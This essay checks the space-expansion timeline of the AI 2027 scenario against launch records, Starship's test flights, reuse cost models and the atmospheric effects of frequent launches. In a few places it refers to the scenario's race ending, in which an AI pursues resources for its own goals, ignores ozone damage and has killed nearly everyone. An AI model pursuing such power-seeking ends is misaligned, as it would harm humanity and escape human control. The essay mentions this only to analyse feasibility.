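The most detailed challenge from readers of *Part 1* was about chips. One commenter thought it would be hard to double production of cutting-edge semiconductors every year, even with massive spending, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital a robot economy needs. He conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that a larger sector in his tables might hide the problem. The small share isn't very reassuring, since every robot needs chips and more money can't always speed up their supply.

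Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. He may well be right, but a twentyfold increase is only a little over four doublings, and the satellite rings require 28.

Experience with real robots gives reasons for both doubt and optimism. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* recalls a robotics company that had a working product and, six years later, had grown but was not ubiquitous. Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Neither company had a superintelligence in charge, and robot output can grow quickly even without one. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers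 made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and were doubling production every six months. At that rate, they would reach a million a month in about 2030. Growth from such a small base often slows, but the first robot milestone in *AI 2027* is only about a year ahead of this trend.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the models calculate what an economy could do if its owners reinvested nearly everything, and assume that they would want to.

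### Why growth would leave the Earth

People currently use about 20 terawatts of energy. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use would have to double 12 or 13 times to match it.

Heat causes trouble well before that. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and fossil, fission and fusion plants add theirs to what the Sun provides. After six doublings, this extra heat would be about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or 2.4 watts per square metre, compared with a little under 4 from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After about nine doublings, the extra heat would approach 10%. At 10%, the Earth would have to warm by about 6°C to radiate the heat away, not counting effects such as melting ice.

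Solar panels avoid much of this problem because the ground under them would have absorbed a good part of the sunlight anyway. (The icecaps, where *AI 2027* puts some of its panels, are an exception because ice reflects most sunlight.) But the land available for panels is limited. Covering all the land on Earth with Binder's design would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, eight doublings above current use. Copper may run short sooner. Binder expects it to become a constraint only when panels cover most of the land, but according to his table, known copper resources are enough to cover less than a third of the land.

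Earth is therefore roughly full after eight or nine doublings from today's energy use. That takes eight or nine years at one doubling a year, and less than a year at one a month.

Human demand for more output would slow earlier. One reader of *Part 1* asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. New goods and services would add to demand, but most growth beyond that probably needs another purpose. Other readers suggested arms races and grand ideological projects. *AI 2027* first has an arms race, then an AI that wants resources for its own research.

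Even an economy with such a purpose has a reason to stay on Earth while there is room, because machinery can't build anything while it is travelling. If the economy doubles every year, equipment that spends six months in transit misses growth of about 40%. If it doubles every month, the same equipment could have multiplied 64-fold on Earth. Growth fast enough to build the rings by 2035 makes leaving early look wasteful, although it also fills the Earth sooner. In the race ending, the economy likewise fills the Earth before it expands into space.

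Industry might move to space earlier if permits, land or grid connections are scarce, which can happen even while Earth as a whole has plenty of room. SpaceX already wants to put a million data center satellites in orbit, though Ars Technica's *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* (2026) suggests the plan may be neither practical nor economical. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would make such shortages a weaker reason to move. Rivals might also send equipment early to claim the best sites, even if it would be more productive on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that advanced AI may bring.

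An industry that leaves Earth early has to build up its rockets gradually from something like today's launch rate, while one that waits until the Earth is full starts with a far larger economy and has fewer doublings left. After the economy has doubled eight times, the share of it that goes into launches today would lift about 730,000 tonnes a year. If the AI devoted a hundred times that share to launches, it would start at 73 million tonnes a year and need fewer than 14 doublings to reach a trillion tonnes a year. At one doubling every two months, that takes a little over two years.

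Those last doublings could hardly happen on Earth, however. Launching a trillion tonnes a year out of Earth's gravity takes at least 2,000 terawatts, a hundred times the power people use now. Rockets would need several times more and would release much of it as heat in the atmosphere.

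## The launch record

If space industry starts with rockets from Earth, its first doublings depend on how quickly people, and later robots, can launch more of them. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps a public catalogue of launches and satellites that many other tallies draw on. He counts a record 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, of which 321 succeeded (*Satellite statistics*, Jonathan's Space Pages).

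The 2020 counts below come from Foust's *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025* (2026). Payload's *2024 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025) and BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2024 Year in Review* supply the SpaceX and Chinese launch counts for 2024, and Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) summarises McDowell's annual report for 2025. China's 2024 tonnage comes second-hand from SpaceX S-1 Decoder (2026), an anonymous website that quotes McDowell. Counting rules differ slightly between these sources, so small changes from year to year mean little.

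| Year | Launch attempts, world | SpaceX Falcon launches | Chinese launches | Payload, world (tonnes) | Payload, China (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | 26 | 35 | – | – |
| 2024 | 263 | 134 | 68 | 2,539 | 174 |
| 2025 | 329 | 165 | 92 | 3,194 | 338 |
| 2026, to late September | 226 | – | – | 2,121 | 215 |

China's payload nearly doubled in 2025, which is faster growth than SpaceX managed that year, though from a much smaller base.

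Tonnage is less certain than launch counts. For 2025, McDowell lists 3,194 tonnes and BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* about 2,700. Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) gives 2,867, the figure used to start the growth calculations above. Kadoa is a data company, and its tracker is built on McDowell's catalogue. Starship, SpaceX's new giant rocket, probably explains most of the gap between the two. The catalogue counts the ship itself as payload, so Kadoa leaves Starship flights out. Three Starships flew nearly to orbit in 2025, so the gap is 109 tonnes per ship, a plausible weight for an empty one.

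### How fast SpaceX has grown

SpaceX carried 81% of the world's payload in 2025, and all other rockets combined carried 537 tonnes. Kadoa's yearly figures for SpaceX cover only its Falcon rockets.

| Year | SpaceX payload (tonnes) | Growth on the year before | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 121 | – | – |
| 2020 | 308 | 155% | 9 months |
| 2021 | 389 | 26% | 36 months |
| 2022 | 680 | 75% | 15 months |
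| 2023 | 1,242 | 83% | 14 months |
| 2024 | 1,763 | 42% | 24 months |
| 2025 | 2,330 | 32% | 30 months |
| 2026, to 14 November | 1,683 | – | – |

Over the six years from 2019 to 2025, the average doubling time is

72 months ÷ log₂(2,330 ÷ 121) ≈ 17 months

This figure makes growth look faster because it starts from 2019, when SpaceX had only just begun to launch Starlink, its own broadband satellites. Starlink made up 25% of SpaceX's payload that year and 72% the next. Starting from 2020 instead gives a doubling time of about 21 months.

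Nearly all the growth since 2020 has come from flying more often. Falcon launches rose more than sixfold between 2020 and 2025, while the average load rose only from about 12 tonnes to 14. SpaceX could fly this often because it reuses the booster, the large first stage that does the early part of the climb. By the end of March 2026, 540 of its 620 Falcon 9 launches had used a booster that had flown before, according to the share prospectus that SpaceX S-1 Decoder quotes. One booster has made 34 repeat flights, according to Tunguz, who analysed the same prospectus. But the upper stage, which carries the cargo the rest of the way to orbit, isn't reused, so SpaceX needed 165 new ones in 2025.

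SpaceX is also its own main customer, with Starlink accounting for 84% of the mass it launched in 2025. Without Starlink, the world's payload grew from 568 tonnes in 2021 to 909 in 2025, a doubling time of nearly six years. The 17-month figure therefore reflects SpaceX launching its own satellites rather than growth in outside demand.

Launch rates can also fall for decades. The Soviet Union launched 108 rockets in 1982, about as many as the whole world did in 2020. Russia launched 17 in 2025.

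### Why 2026 is running behind 2025

If Falcon rockets keep up their pace from the first ten and a half months of 2026, they will carry about 1,930 tonnes this year, 17% less than in 2025. Kadoa warns that about a third of this year's Falcon launches still have early mass estimates, but the number of flights has fallen by about the same percentage as tonnage. *再见，猎鹰9号？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, counts 125 Falcon 9 flights by the start of December, a pace of about 136 a year, compared with 165 in 2025.

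All of the decline is in Starlink flights. Falcon 9 made 123 of them in 2025 and 85 in the first eleven months of 2026. It made 43 other flights in 2024, 42 in 2025 and 40 so far in 2026, so outside demand has stayed roughly flat.

SpaceX has been moving Starlink off the Falcon 9 in steps. It flew its last dedicated Falcon 9 Starlink mission from Florida on 25 August 2026 (FOX 35 Orlando, *SpaceX ends Falcon 9 Starlink launches from Florida as Starship era begins*, 2026). It then went more than three weeks, from 19 September to 12 October, without a Falcon 9 Starlink launch (Wall, *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 Starlink mission*, 2026). In November it flew none, for the first time since November 2022 (Wall, *A vision of the future*, 2026).

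A technical fault is an unlikely explanation, because the Falcon 9 still flew six national security missions and a cargo ship to the International Space Station in November. Stephanie Bednarek, a SpaceX vice president, said in July 2025 that Falcon launches would probably peak in 2025 and 2026, and that Starship would then take over a growing share. 财联社 quotes the space commentator Scott Manley, who also sees the month without Falcon 9 Starlink launches as a sign that SpaceX is phasing the rocket out of that role.

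Starship hasn't yet made up the lost tonnage. Its two orbital flights so far have delivered 52 of the new Starlink V3 satellites, which together weigh about 87 tonnes if 60 of them make up a full 100-tonne load. The expected shortfall against 2025 is about 400 tonnes. This may not matter to SpaceX, because it sells internet access, and it says one load of 26 V3 satellites adds as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 Starlink launches. But the drop in mass is a step backwards for an industry that needs trillions of tons in space.

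The launch record also suggests that growth won't be smooth when one rocket replaces another. SpaceX is winding down Starlink flights on Falcon 9, which flew more than three times a week in 2025, while its replacement, Starship, flies every month or two. Deutsche Bank analysts warn that the changeover could leave commercial satellite operators short of rockets from 2029 to 2031.

The Falcon flights of December 2026 follow the same pattern. *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026) lists launches on 4 and 5 December for a Canadian company and the American spy satellite agency, with at least seven more SpaceX missions to orbit due that month. The Falcon missions it names are all for governments or other companies, including Starlink's competitors OneWeb and Amazon. The next Starlink satellites it lists are due to fly on Starship.

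### Starship's first fifteen flights

Starship stands more than 120 metres tall and has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called Ship. SpaceX intends to reuse both. The company spent about a decade developing the rocket before the first orbital flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks*.

The complete rocket first flew in April 2023. SpaceX launched it twice that year, four times in 2024 and five times in 2025. The 2025 flights were meant to stay short of orbit, usually by getting close to orbital speed and then falling back. This is safer for a test because a ship that can't restart its engines still comes down where its operators expect. The National Space Society recounts that several missions early in 2025 ended in catastrophic failure, and only three of that year's five reached their intended near-orbital altitude.

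SpaceX then changed the design, and Version 3 first flew on 22 May 2026, on Flight 12. The American aviation regulator had to close a mishap investigation into that flight before the next one, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16*. On 16 July, SpaceX aborted the launch of Flight 13 after the engines ignited, then worked on them for a week before it was ready to try again, according to headlines in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches Starlink mission from Cape Canaveral* (2026). Flight 13 launched in late July and released the first V3 satellites on a suborbital path.

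Flight 14 reached orbit on 28 September 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first flight, and released 26 V3 satellites.

Flight 15 lifted off from Texas on the afternoon of 13 November. SpaceX had planned to catch both stages with the launch tower's mechanical arms, which would save the weight of landing legs and return each stage to the launch site. The booster separated after about two and a half minutes and turned back, but SpaceX called off the catch and brought it down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026). Ship reached an orbit about 275 km up and released another 26 satellites. After more than 20 hours, it restarted an engine to leave orbit, flew back towards Texas and lit three engines to slow down. The tower caught it on the afternoon of 14 November. *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*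 (Xinhua, 2026) reports that this was the first time SpaceX had recovered a Ship this way.

SpaceX advertises that Starship can carry 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit with both stages reused. Its loads so far have been 26 satellites against a stated capacity of 60, or roughly 43 tonnes if 60 satellites weigh 100 tonnes. Test flights often carry less than a full load, so this doesn't show that Starship will miss its target. But it has not yet carried 100 tonnes to orbit, let alone recovered both stages after doing so.

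Catching a stage is only the first step toward reuse. SpaceX has recovered three first-version Super Heavy boosters and flown two of them again, but it has not recovered any version 3 boosters. It has caught one Ship and has not yet flown any Ship twice. Rapid reuse would mean flying the same vehicle again within days, with little repair. The cost per kilogram will depend largely on how much work each flight requires. Ship is harder to reuse than the booster because it returns from orbital speed, and SpaceX gained no experience with that from the Falcon 9.

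SpaceX is aiming to launch Flight 16 on 16 December at the earliest, again with 26 V3 satellites. It fired the engines of both stages on the ground on 5 December. A launch on the 16th would come 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap between two Starship flights so far, according to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026). At that rate, Starship would fly 11 times a year and carry about 480 tonnes with its present load, or about 1,100 tonnes with the advertised load. Even the larger figure is less than half of what Falcon rockets carried in 2025.

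### Other reusable rockets

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, flew its New Glenn twice in 2025 and landed the booster on the second attempt, according to Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*. By the end of June 2026, however, the company was planning New Glenn's return to flight, according to a headline in Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to deploy first Starlink V3 satellites on suborbital Starship-Super Heavy flight* (2026). In China, the private company Landspace failed to recover the first stage of its Zhuque-3 in 2025, and an attempt with the Long March 12A also failed. China's moon programme has since tested a soft landing on water with the first stage of its Long March 10A, according to *2026 in spaceflight*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Chinese organisations flew 25 types of rocket in 2025, with fewer than four launches per type on average, so none of them got nearly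 as much practice as SpaceX gets from flying one design 165 times. They may still develop reusable rockets faster than SpaceX did, since they know it can be done. But Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026) listed its 20 most anticipated launches and landings of 2026, and only one had happened by the middle of the year.

### Seventeen months against seven weeks

If everything is launched from Earth, the race ending of *AI 2027* requires the yearly payload to double every seven weeks, about ten times as fast as SpaceX's average from 2019 to 2025. With SpaceX's doubling time, the yearly payload would grow seven- to ninefold from its 2025 level in the four to four and a half years available, reaching between 20,000 and 26,000 tonnes. At that pace, reaching a trillion tonnes a year would take about 40 years.

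The 17 months are evidence of what a well-funded company has sustained, but they are a poor estimate of what a robot economy could do and set no upper limit on it. SpaceX had to pay human workers, fund each expansion and find a use for what it launched. An AI that wants as much material in orbit as possible would not lack demand, and robots could build launch pads and rocket factories in parallel. Even without superintelligence, SpaceX's planned data center satellites may soon sharply increase demand.

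The time it takes to make a new rocket work is a more serious problem for the schedule. The Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, made 26 flights in 2020 and reached 165 a year only in 2025. Foust notes that new launch systems have needed several years to build up their flight rate after reaching orbit. Two American rockets, Vulcan and New Glenn, and Europe's Ariane 6 made a total of seven flights in 2025.

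A superintelligence could shorten parts of this process. Better simulations might have caught some of Starship's faults before they destroyed a vehicle, and a special economic zone could waive the mishap investigations. With plenty of rockets in stock, engineers could test a fix without waiting for the next one to be built. They would still have to fly the rocket, look at what broke and change the design. Flights 14 and 15 were 46 days apart, and the race ending requires the entire launch industry to double in about that time.

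The robots would have less to invent if people had already made Starship reliable before superintelligence arrived. With 165 flights a year carrying 100 tonnes each, Starship would launch 16,500 tonnes a year. Reaching that rate would complete about two and a half of the 28 doublings between the 2025 rate and a trillion tonnes a year. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wants more than 10,000 Starship flights a year by 2030. With full loads, 10,000 flights would carry a million tonnes a year, or between eight and nine doublings. If the world's payload doubled every 17 months from 2025, it would reach a million tonnes a year in about 2037.

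## What reusable rockets cost and what limits their number

Ten thousand Starship flights a year, each with a full 100-tonne load, would carry a million tonnes to orbit. At $100 million a flight, they would cost $1 trillion, roughly the American defence budget. At $4 million a flight, they would cost $40 billion, which is less than several technology companies each invest in a year. The same rocket could cost either amount per flight, depending mostly on how many times each vehicle flies and how many flights share the cost of staff and launch sites.

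### The cost of one flight

The cost per kilogram is the cost of a flight divided by its payload:

cost per kilogram = (V / n + R + P + F / f) / M

V is the cost of building the vehicle, and n is the number of flights it makes before it wears out or crashes. R is the cost of refurbishment, meaning the inspections and repairs between flights, and P is the cost of propellant for one flight. F is the yearly fixed cost of launch sites, staff and factories, which the operator pays even if nothing flies, and f is the number of flights a year across the whole fleet. M is the payload in kilograms.

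For Starship, The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* puts V at about $90 million. SpaceX's share-sale prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the payload as 100 tonnes. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025), a study of the carbon footprint of launching computers, lists a full propellant load as 1,030 tonnes of liquid methane and 3,870 tonnes of liquid oxygen. If methane costs $500 a tonne and oxygen $100, a full load costs about $1 million.

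The other two inputs, refurbishment and fixed costs, are guesses. Nobody knows what it costs to refurbish a Ship, Starship's upper stage, because none has flown twice. *SpaceX files for the largest IPO*, from the investment newsletter LongYield, gives about $250,000 for refurbishing a Falcon 9 booster. Starship is much larger, and its upper stage returns from orbital speed, so $1 million is an optimistic central figure. According to the prospectus, SpaceX's launch business spent about $1.7 billion in 2025 on everything except Starship research. That total includes flights for customers, so $1 billion a year seems a reasonable rough estimate of fixed costs.

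The table gives costs in dollars per kilogram. The figures in its last column are based on $50–150 million for the vehicle, $0.25–10 million for refurbishment, $0.5–2 million for propellant and $0.5–3 billion a year for fixed costs.

| Flights per vehicle | Flights a year | Vehicle | Refurbishment | Propellant | Fixed costs | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,010 | 560–1,820 |
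| 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 210 | 110–570 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 129 | 60–440 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,029 | 510–3,140 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 39 | 18–165 |

When SpaceX discards the rocket after one flight, the vehicle accounts for nine-tenths of the cost. Flying each vehicle ten times cuts the total by about $800 a kilogram. Flying it 100 times saves only another $81 a kilogram, because by then fixed costs make up more than three-quarters of the remaining cost.

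That is why launch frequency matters as much as reuse. At ten flights a year, twice as many as Starship made in 2025, fixed costs come to $100 million per flight. At that rate, delivering cargo on a vehicle that lasts a hundred flights costs slightly more than using a single-use vehicle in a fleet that launches a hundred times a year.

SpaceX's target is $10–100 a kilogram. According to The Next Web, this depends on a single assumption, that a vehicle can fly 100 times. With the central figures above, the fleet also has to fly about 140 times a year to get below $100. At $10 a kilogram, almost all the money would go to propellant.

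If refurbishment costs $10 million a flight instead of $1 million, the $39 in the last row becomes $129. All the figures assume full loads. With 43 tonnes, roughly what Starship has carried so far, they would be 2.3 times as high.

The first row agrees with an outside estimate. Tim Farrar, a satellite analyst quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026), thinks a launch may cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 a kilogram, if SpaceX doesn't achieve full reuse. He adds that the company could then fly only as often as it can build upper stages. Reuse therefore spreads the cost of each vehicle over more flights and lets the fleet fly more often.

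The formula leaves out development costs. Roulette and Wang reported for Reuters in May 2026 that SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship. Spread over 1,000 full flights, that adds $150 a kilogram, but over 100,000 flights it adds $1.50.

### What Falcon 9 costs and what customers pay

In published figures for Falcon 9, SpaceX's cost per flight is often confused with the price customers pay. The prospectus cites NASA for a "launch cost" of about $2,700 a kilogram, against a historical average of $18,500. The $2,700 looks like a list price of about $62 million divided by 23 tonnes, the most a Falcon 9 can lift when SpaceX doesn't recover the booster. The average load in 2025 was about 14 tonnes.

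Before inflation, SpaceX's list price has hardly changed in ten years. *The Crisis in Astrophysics and Planetary Science* (2016) gave the advertised price as about $3,000 a kilogram and predicted that reusable boosters would halve it. SpaceX has since flown used boosters more than 500 times, and LongYield gives a list price of about $74 million, or $3,200 a kilogram at full capacity. After inflation, that is perhaps a fifth cheaper than in 2016.

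SpaceX's own cost per flight has probably fallen much further, but the company doesn't disclose it. New Space Economy, a website that covers the industry, notes that the prospectus gives no internal cost for a Falcon 9 launch. *SpaceX IPO*, by the consultants Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), also finds that the prospectus leaves the cost structure unclear. One reason is that SpaceX counts the cost of Starlink launches as part of the cost of the satellites.

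Outside estimates of the cost run from $15 million to $28 million a flight, according to the blog Live in the Future. The accounts show that the launch business spent $1.7 billion outside Starship research, a crude average of $41 million for each of its 42 customer flights in 2025. That figure includes crew capsules and general overheads, so the lower estimates could still be right.

If those estimates are right, the list price is between 2.6 and 5 times what another flight costs SpaceX, and customers have seen little of the saving from reuse. The economists Terzi and Nicoli (2026) warn in *From Sputnik to Starship* that a company with so little competition has a strong incentive to charge more. The markup affects anyone buying a launch, but an AI that owned its rockets would pay only the cost.

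### The Space Shuttle's promises

Engineers have promised cheap reusable rockets before. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021) reports that in the early 1970s most experts expected launches to cost $2,200 a kilogram within a few years, and that forecasts for the 1980s were as low as $400–600, both in 2015 dollars. NASA built the Space Shuttle partly to lower launch costs. One early plan called for about one flight a week, and in 1985 NASA still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and never more than nine times in one year.

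Launching a kilogram in the Shuttle era cost about $54,500, according to Galinger (2026) in *Starship’s real test may begin after launch*. That is roughly a hundred times the forecast. The Saturn V, the Moon rocket that the Shuttle replaced, cost about $6,300 a kilogram in 1969 even though each rocket flew only once, according to *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021).

Launch cost figures for the Shuttle, Falcon and Starship measure different things (Brown 2026, *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000 in the Space Shuttle*). The Shuttle's figure spreads the cost of the whole programme over its flights, Falcon's is a price, and Starship's is a target. The Shuttle was still far more expensive than its backers had promised, and its low flight rate explains much of the overrun. Suppose a programme of about that size has fixed costs of $3 billion a year and carries 27.5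 tonnes per flight. The fixed costs alone would come to $24,000 a kilogram at the Shuttle's average of 4.5 flights a year, but $2,100 at one flight a week.

There are good reasons to expect Starship to do better. SpaceX has already flown partly reusable rockets more than three times a week, and it has its own satellites to fill them. Losing a vehicle also delays SpaceX less. NASA's orbiters carried crews, and each of the two fatal accidents grounded the fleet for more than two years, whereas SpaceX can crash an uncrewed Starship and try again within months.

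But the Falcon 9 reuses only its booster. The Shuttle's orbiter needed a lot of work between flights, including a tile-by-tile inspection of its heat shield, and Starship's upper stage has to survive the same kind of return. In its prospectus, quoted in The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026), SpaceX admits "a number of material challenges and uncertainties" in reaching its target cadence.

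### How fast costs fall with experience

Forecasters can estimate the cost of a flight by extending the past cost trend, as Forethought did for robots, instead of adding up the flight's individual costs. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a steady percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles.

Terzi and Nicoli fitted this law to 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. The average cost per kilogram fell from about $87,000 to $3,868 (in 2024 dollars), or by 21.2% for each doubling of the total payload launched. These figures assume that every rocket carried its maximum payload. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs set to plummet* puts worldwide capacity in 2025 at 4,900 tonnes, but the actual cargo was about 2,870 tonnes, so the cost per kilogram carried was closer to $6,600.

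Most of the recent fall in launch costs came from customers switching to cheaper rockets. Within one family of rockets, costs fell by only 6% per doubling of total payload, or 8% since the Cold War, while the average across all rockets fell by 44% per doubling after the Cold War. Depending on the rate, cutting the cost from $3,868 to $100 takes about six doublings (at 44%), fifteen (at 21.2%) or 44 (at 8%).

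Their central forecast is $1,600 a kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040. It uses a faster rate, which they fitted to the years since 2010. At the slower rate of 21.2% per doubling of total payload, reaching $300 would take almost eleven doublings, or more than a thousandfold increase, but yearly payload in their central scenario grows less than sevenfold by 2040. The forecast therefore depends on further changes like the one from older rockets to the Falcon 9. If Starship works, such a change may well happen once more. A superintelligence could also design better rockets, but launching the same design repeatedly would reduce costs much more slowly.

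Other studies reach lower figures by assuming more flights. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), by researchers at Google, finds a learning rate of about 20% in SpaceX's prices. If that rate continues and Starship flies about 180 times a year, launch prices could fall below $200 a kilogram by about 2035. The formula above gives $166 a kilogram at the same flight rate, with ten flights per vehicle.

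*Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) projects a launch cost of $30 a kilogram after 30 years, but only with about 11 launches a day, a rate comparable to Elon Musk's plans for settling Mars. The formula again gives a similar figure, about $32 a kilogram for 4,000 flights a year and a hundred flights per vehicle. Both methods suggest that very cheap launches are plausible if there is enough cargo to fill them, but neither shows who would want to launch that much.

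### What robots could make cheaper

A robot economy with its own uses for space would supply the cargo and could also cut most of the terms in the formula, because wages make up much of the cost of building rockets, refurbishing them and running launch sites. Robots could also make reuse less important. At 39 engines per rocket, launching 10,000 Starships a year and discarding each after one flight would take 390,000 new engines a year, compared with 3,900 if each vehicle flew a hundred times. An industry that makes a million robots a month might be able to build the larger number.

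Propellant use is harder to reduce. The methane in a full Starship holds about 140 kilowatt-hours of energy for every kilogram of payload, which is about as much as an average American home uses in electricity over five days. In principle, putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit takes about 9 kilowatt-hours. A chemical rocket needs so much more because it uses most of its propellant to lift and accelerate the rest. Cheaper energy would make propellant cheaper, but robots would still have to supply that energy.

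### Ten thousand flights a year

SpaceX already has plans on this scale. The company says in its prospectus that launching 100 gigawatts of orbital data centers a year would require about a million tonnes of payload and thousands of flights. *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (2026) cites an estimate of up to 15,300 Starship launches a year for the proposed constellation.

The supply of fuel and oxygen wouldn't prevent ten thousand flights. They would burn 10.3 million tonnes of methane, about a third of one percent of the world's annual natural gas production. They would also need 38.7 million tonnes of liquid oxygen, which factories make by cooling air. Making it would take about twenty of the largest existing air separation plants and two to four gigawatts of electricity. The flights would emit about 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than a tenth of one percent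 of the world's annual emissions.

Building enough launch pads is a bigger job. SpaceX flew 165 Falcon rockets from three pads in 2025, or 55 per pad. At that rate, 10,000 flights a year would need about 180 pads. SpaceX hopes to launch several times a day from each pad, which would reduce the number needed to about ten.

Airspace may be the harder problem. Ten thousand flights a year means 27 launches a day, plus the return of 27 boosters and 27 upper stages. Falcon rockets succeed more than 99% of the time, but even a 1% failure rate would produce a hundred failures a year, or one every three or four days. Aircraft would have to stay well clear of falling debris, so most launches would probably have to move to remote coasts or platforms at sea. A special economic zone could waive the paperwork, but ships and aircraft would still need protection from debris.

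### Soot, ozone and falling metal

Rocket exhaust does unusual damage because of where it is released. A typical rocket burns about two-thirds of its propellant above the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere, where most weather occurs, and the stratosphere, according to *Space Sustainability* (2026). Rain doesn't wash pollution out of the stratosphere, which also contains the ozone layer.

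*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell, Bannister and colleagues, 2025) uses a climate model to simulate two launch rates with the mix of rockets that flew in 2019. At 884 launches a year, ozone outside the polar regions fell by 0.17%, although the uncertainty range includes no loss. At 2,040 launches a year, it fell by 0.29%, with a range of 0.04% to 0.54%. For comparison, the ozone layer is still about 2% thinner than before industrial chemicals damaged it, and it has been recovering by about 0.3% a decade.

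Scaling these results up to 10,000 Starships would be a mistake. Much of the loss comes from chlorine, which only solid-fuel boosters emit, and Starship has no such boosters. An article in The Space Review argues that newer rockets are already eliminating many of the emissions that worry researchers. That is right about chlorine, but a Starship burns about ten times as much propellant as a Falcon 9, and Revell and colleagues' model doesn't include methane-fueled rockets like Starship.

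Soot is the main unknown. *Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere* (Dumé, 2026) reports that soot warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone, and that soot from rockets stays in the upper atmosphere much longer than soot from the ground. The 2,040 launches in the model emit 4,250 tonnes of soot a year into the stratosphere. Ten thousand Starships would burn about 33 million tonnes of propellant above the tropopause, so they would match that amount if each kilogram of propellant produced 0.13 grams of soot.

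Water is easier to estimate. Burning that much methane would put about 15 million tonnes of water vapour a year into the stratosphere and above, nearly 150 times as much as the 2,040 launches in the model. The Hunga Tonga eruption in 2022 injected about ten times the rockets' yearly total. But the rockets would add water every year, and it takes several years to clear, so it would accumulate.

Full reuse also causes some pollution, because anything that re-enters the atmosphere at high speed heats the air enough to form nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions* (Ryan, Marais and colleagues, 2022) found that re-entry heating caused as much of the ozone loss from rockets in 2019 as chlorine did. The total loss was only about 0.01%, but 10,000 Ships returning each year would bring about a million tonnes back through the atmosphere,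 even if they were empty.

Satellites also leave metals in the atmosphere when they fall and burn up. Undark (2025) reports that researchers have already found aluminium, copper and lithium from spacecraft in stratospheric particles. Satellites in low Earth orbit last about five years, so launching a million tonnes a year would eventually mean burning up about as much each year. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes a simulation by the American agency NOAA that assumed only 10,000 tonnes a year. In the simulation, the particles heated parts of the upper atmosphere and slightly weakened the springtime ozone hole, so it isn't obvious whether the overall effect on ozone would be harmful.

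Revell and colleagues cite a study in which a much larger quantity, five million tonnes of aluminium oxide a year, thinned the ozone layer by 10%. If aluminium makes up a third of the satellites' mass, a million tonnes of satellites would produce about 600,000 tonnes of oxide, and simple scaling gives an ozone loss of a little over 1%. Cargo bound for the Moon or Mercury wouldn't add to this because it doesn't return to Earth.

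These effects would give a human government good reason to limit launches. They would not stop the AI in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because robots don't need an ozone layer and nearly everyone is dead by the time the AI expands into space.

### A trillion tonnes

Even that AI could not ignore the limits on launching larger quantities. A trillion tonnes of payload would take ten billion Starship flights, or about 317 launches a second for a year.

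They would burn 10.3 trillion tonnes of methane, which is more than 3,000 years of the world's gas production and roughly 70 times its proven gas reserves. They would use about 3% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and their exhaust would contain more than eight times as much carbon dioxide as the atmosphere does now. This would only bring the cargo to low Earth orbit, and sending it on towards the Sun would take more propellant.

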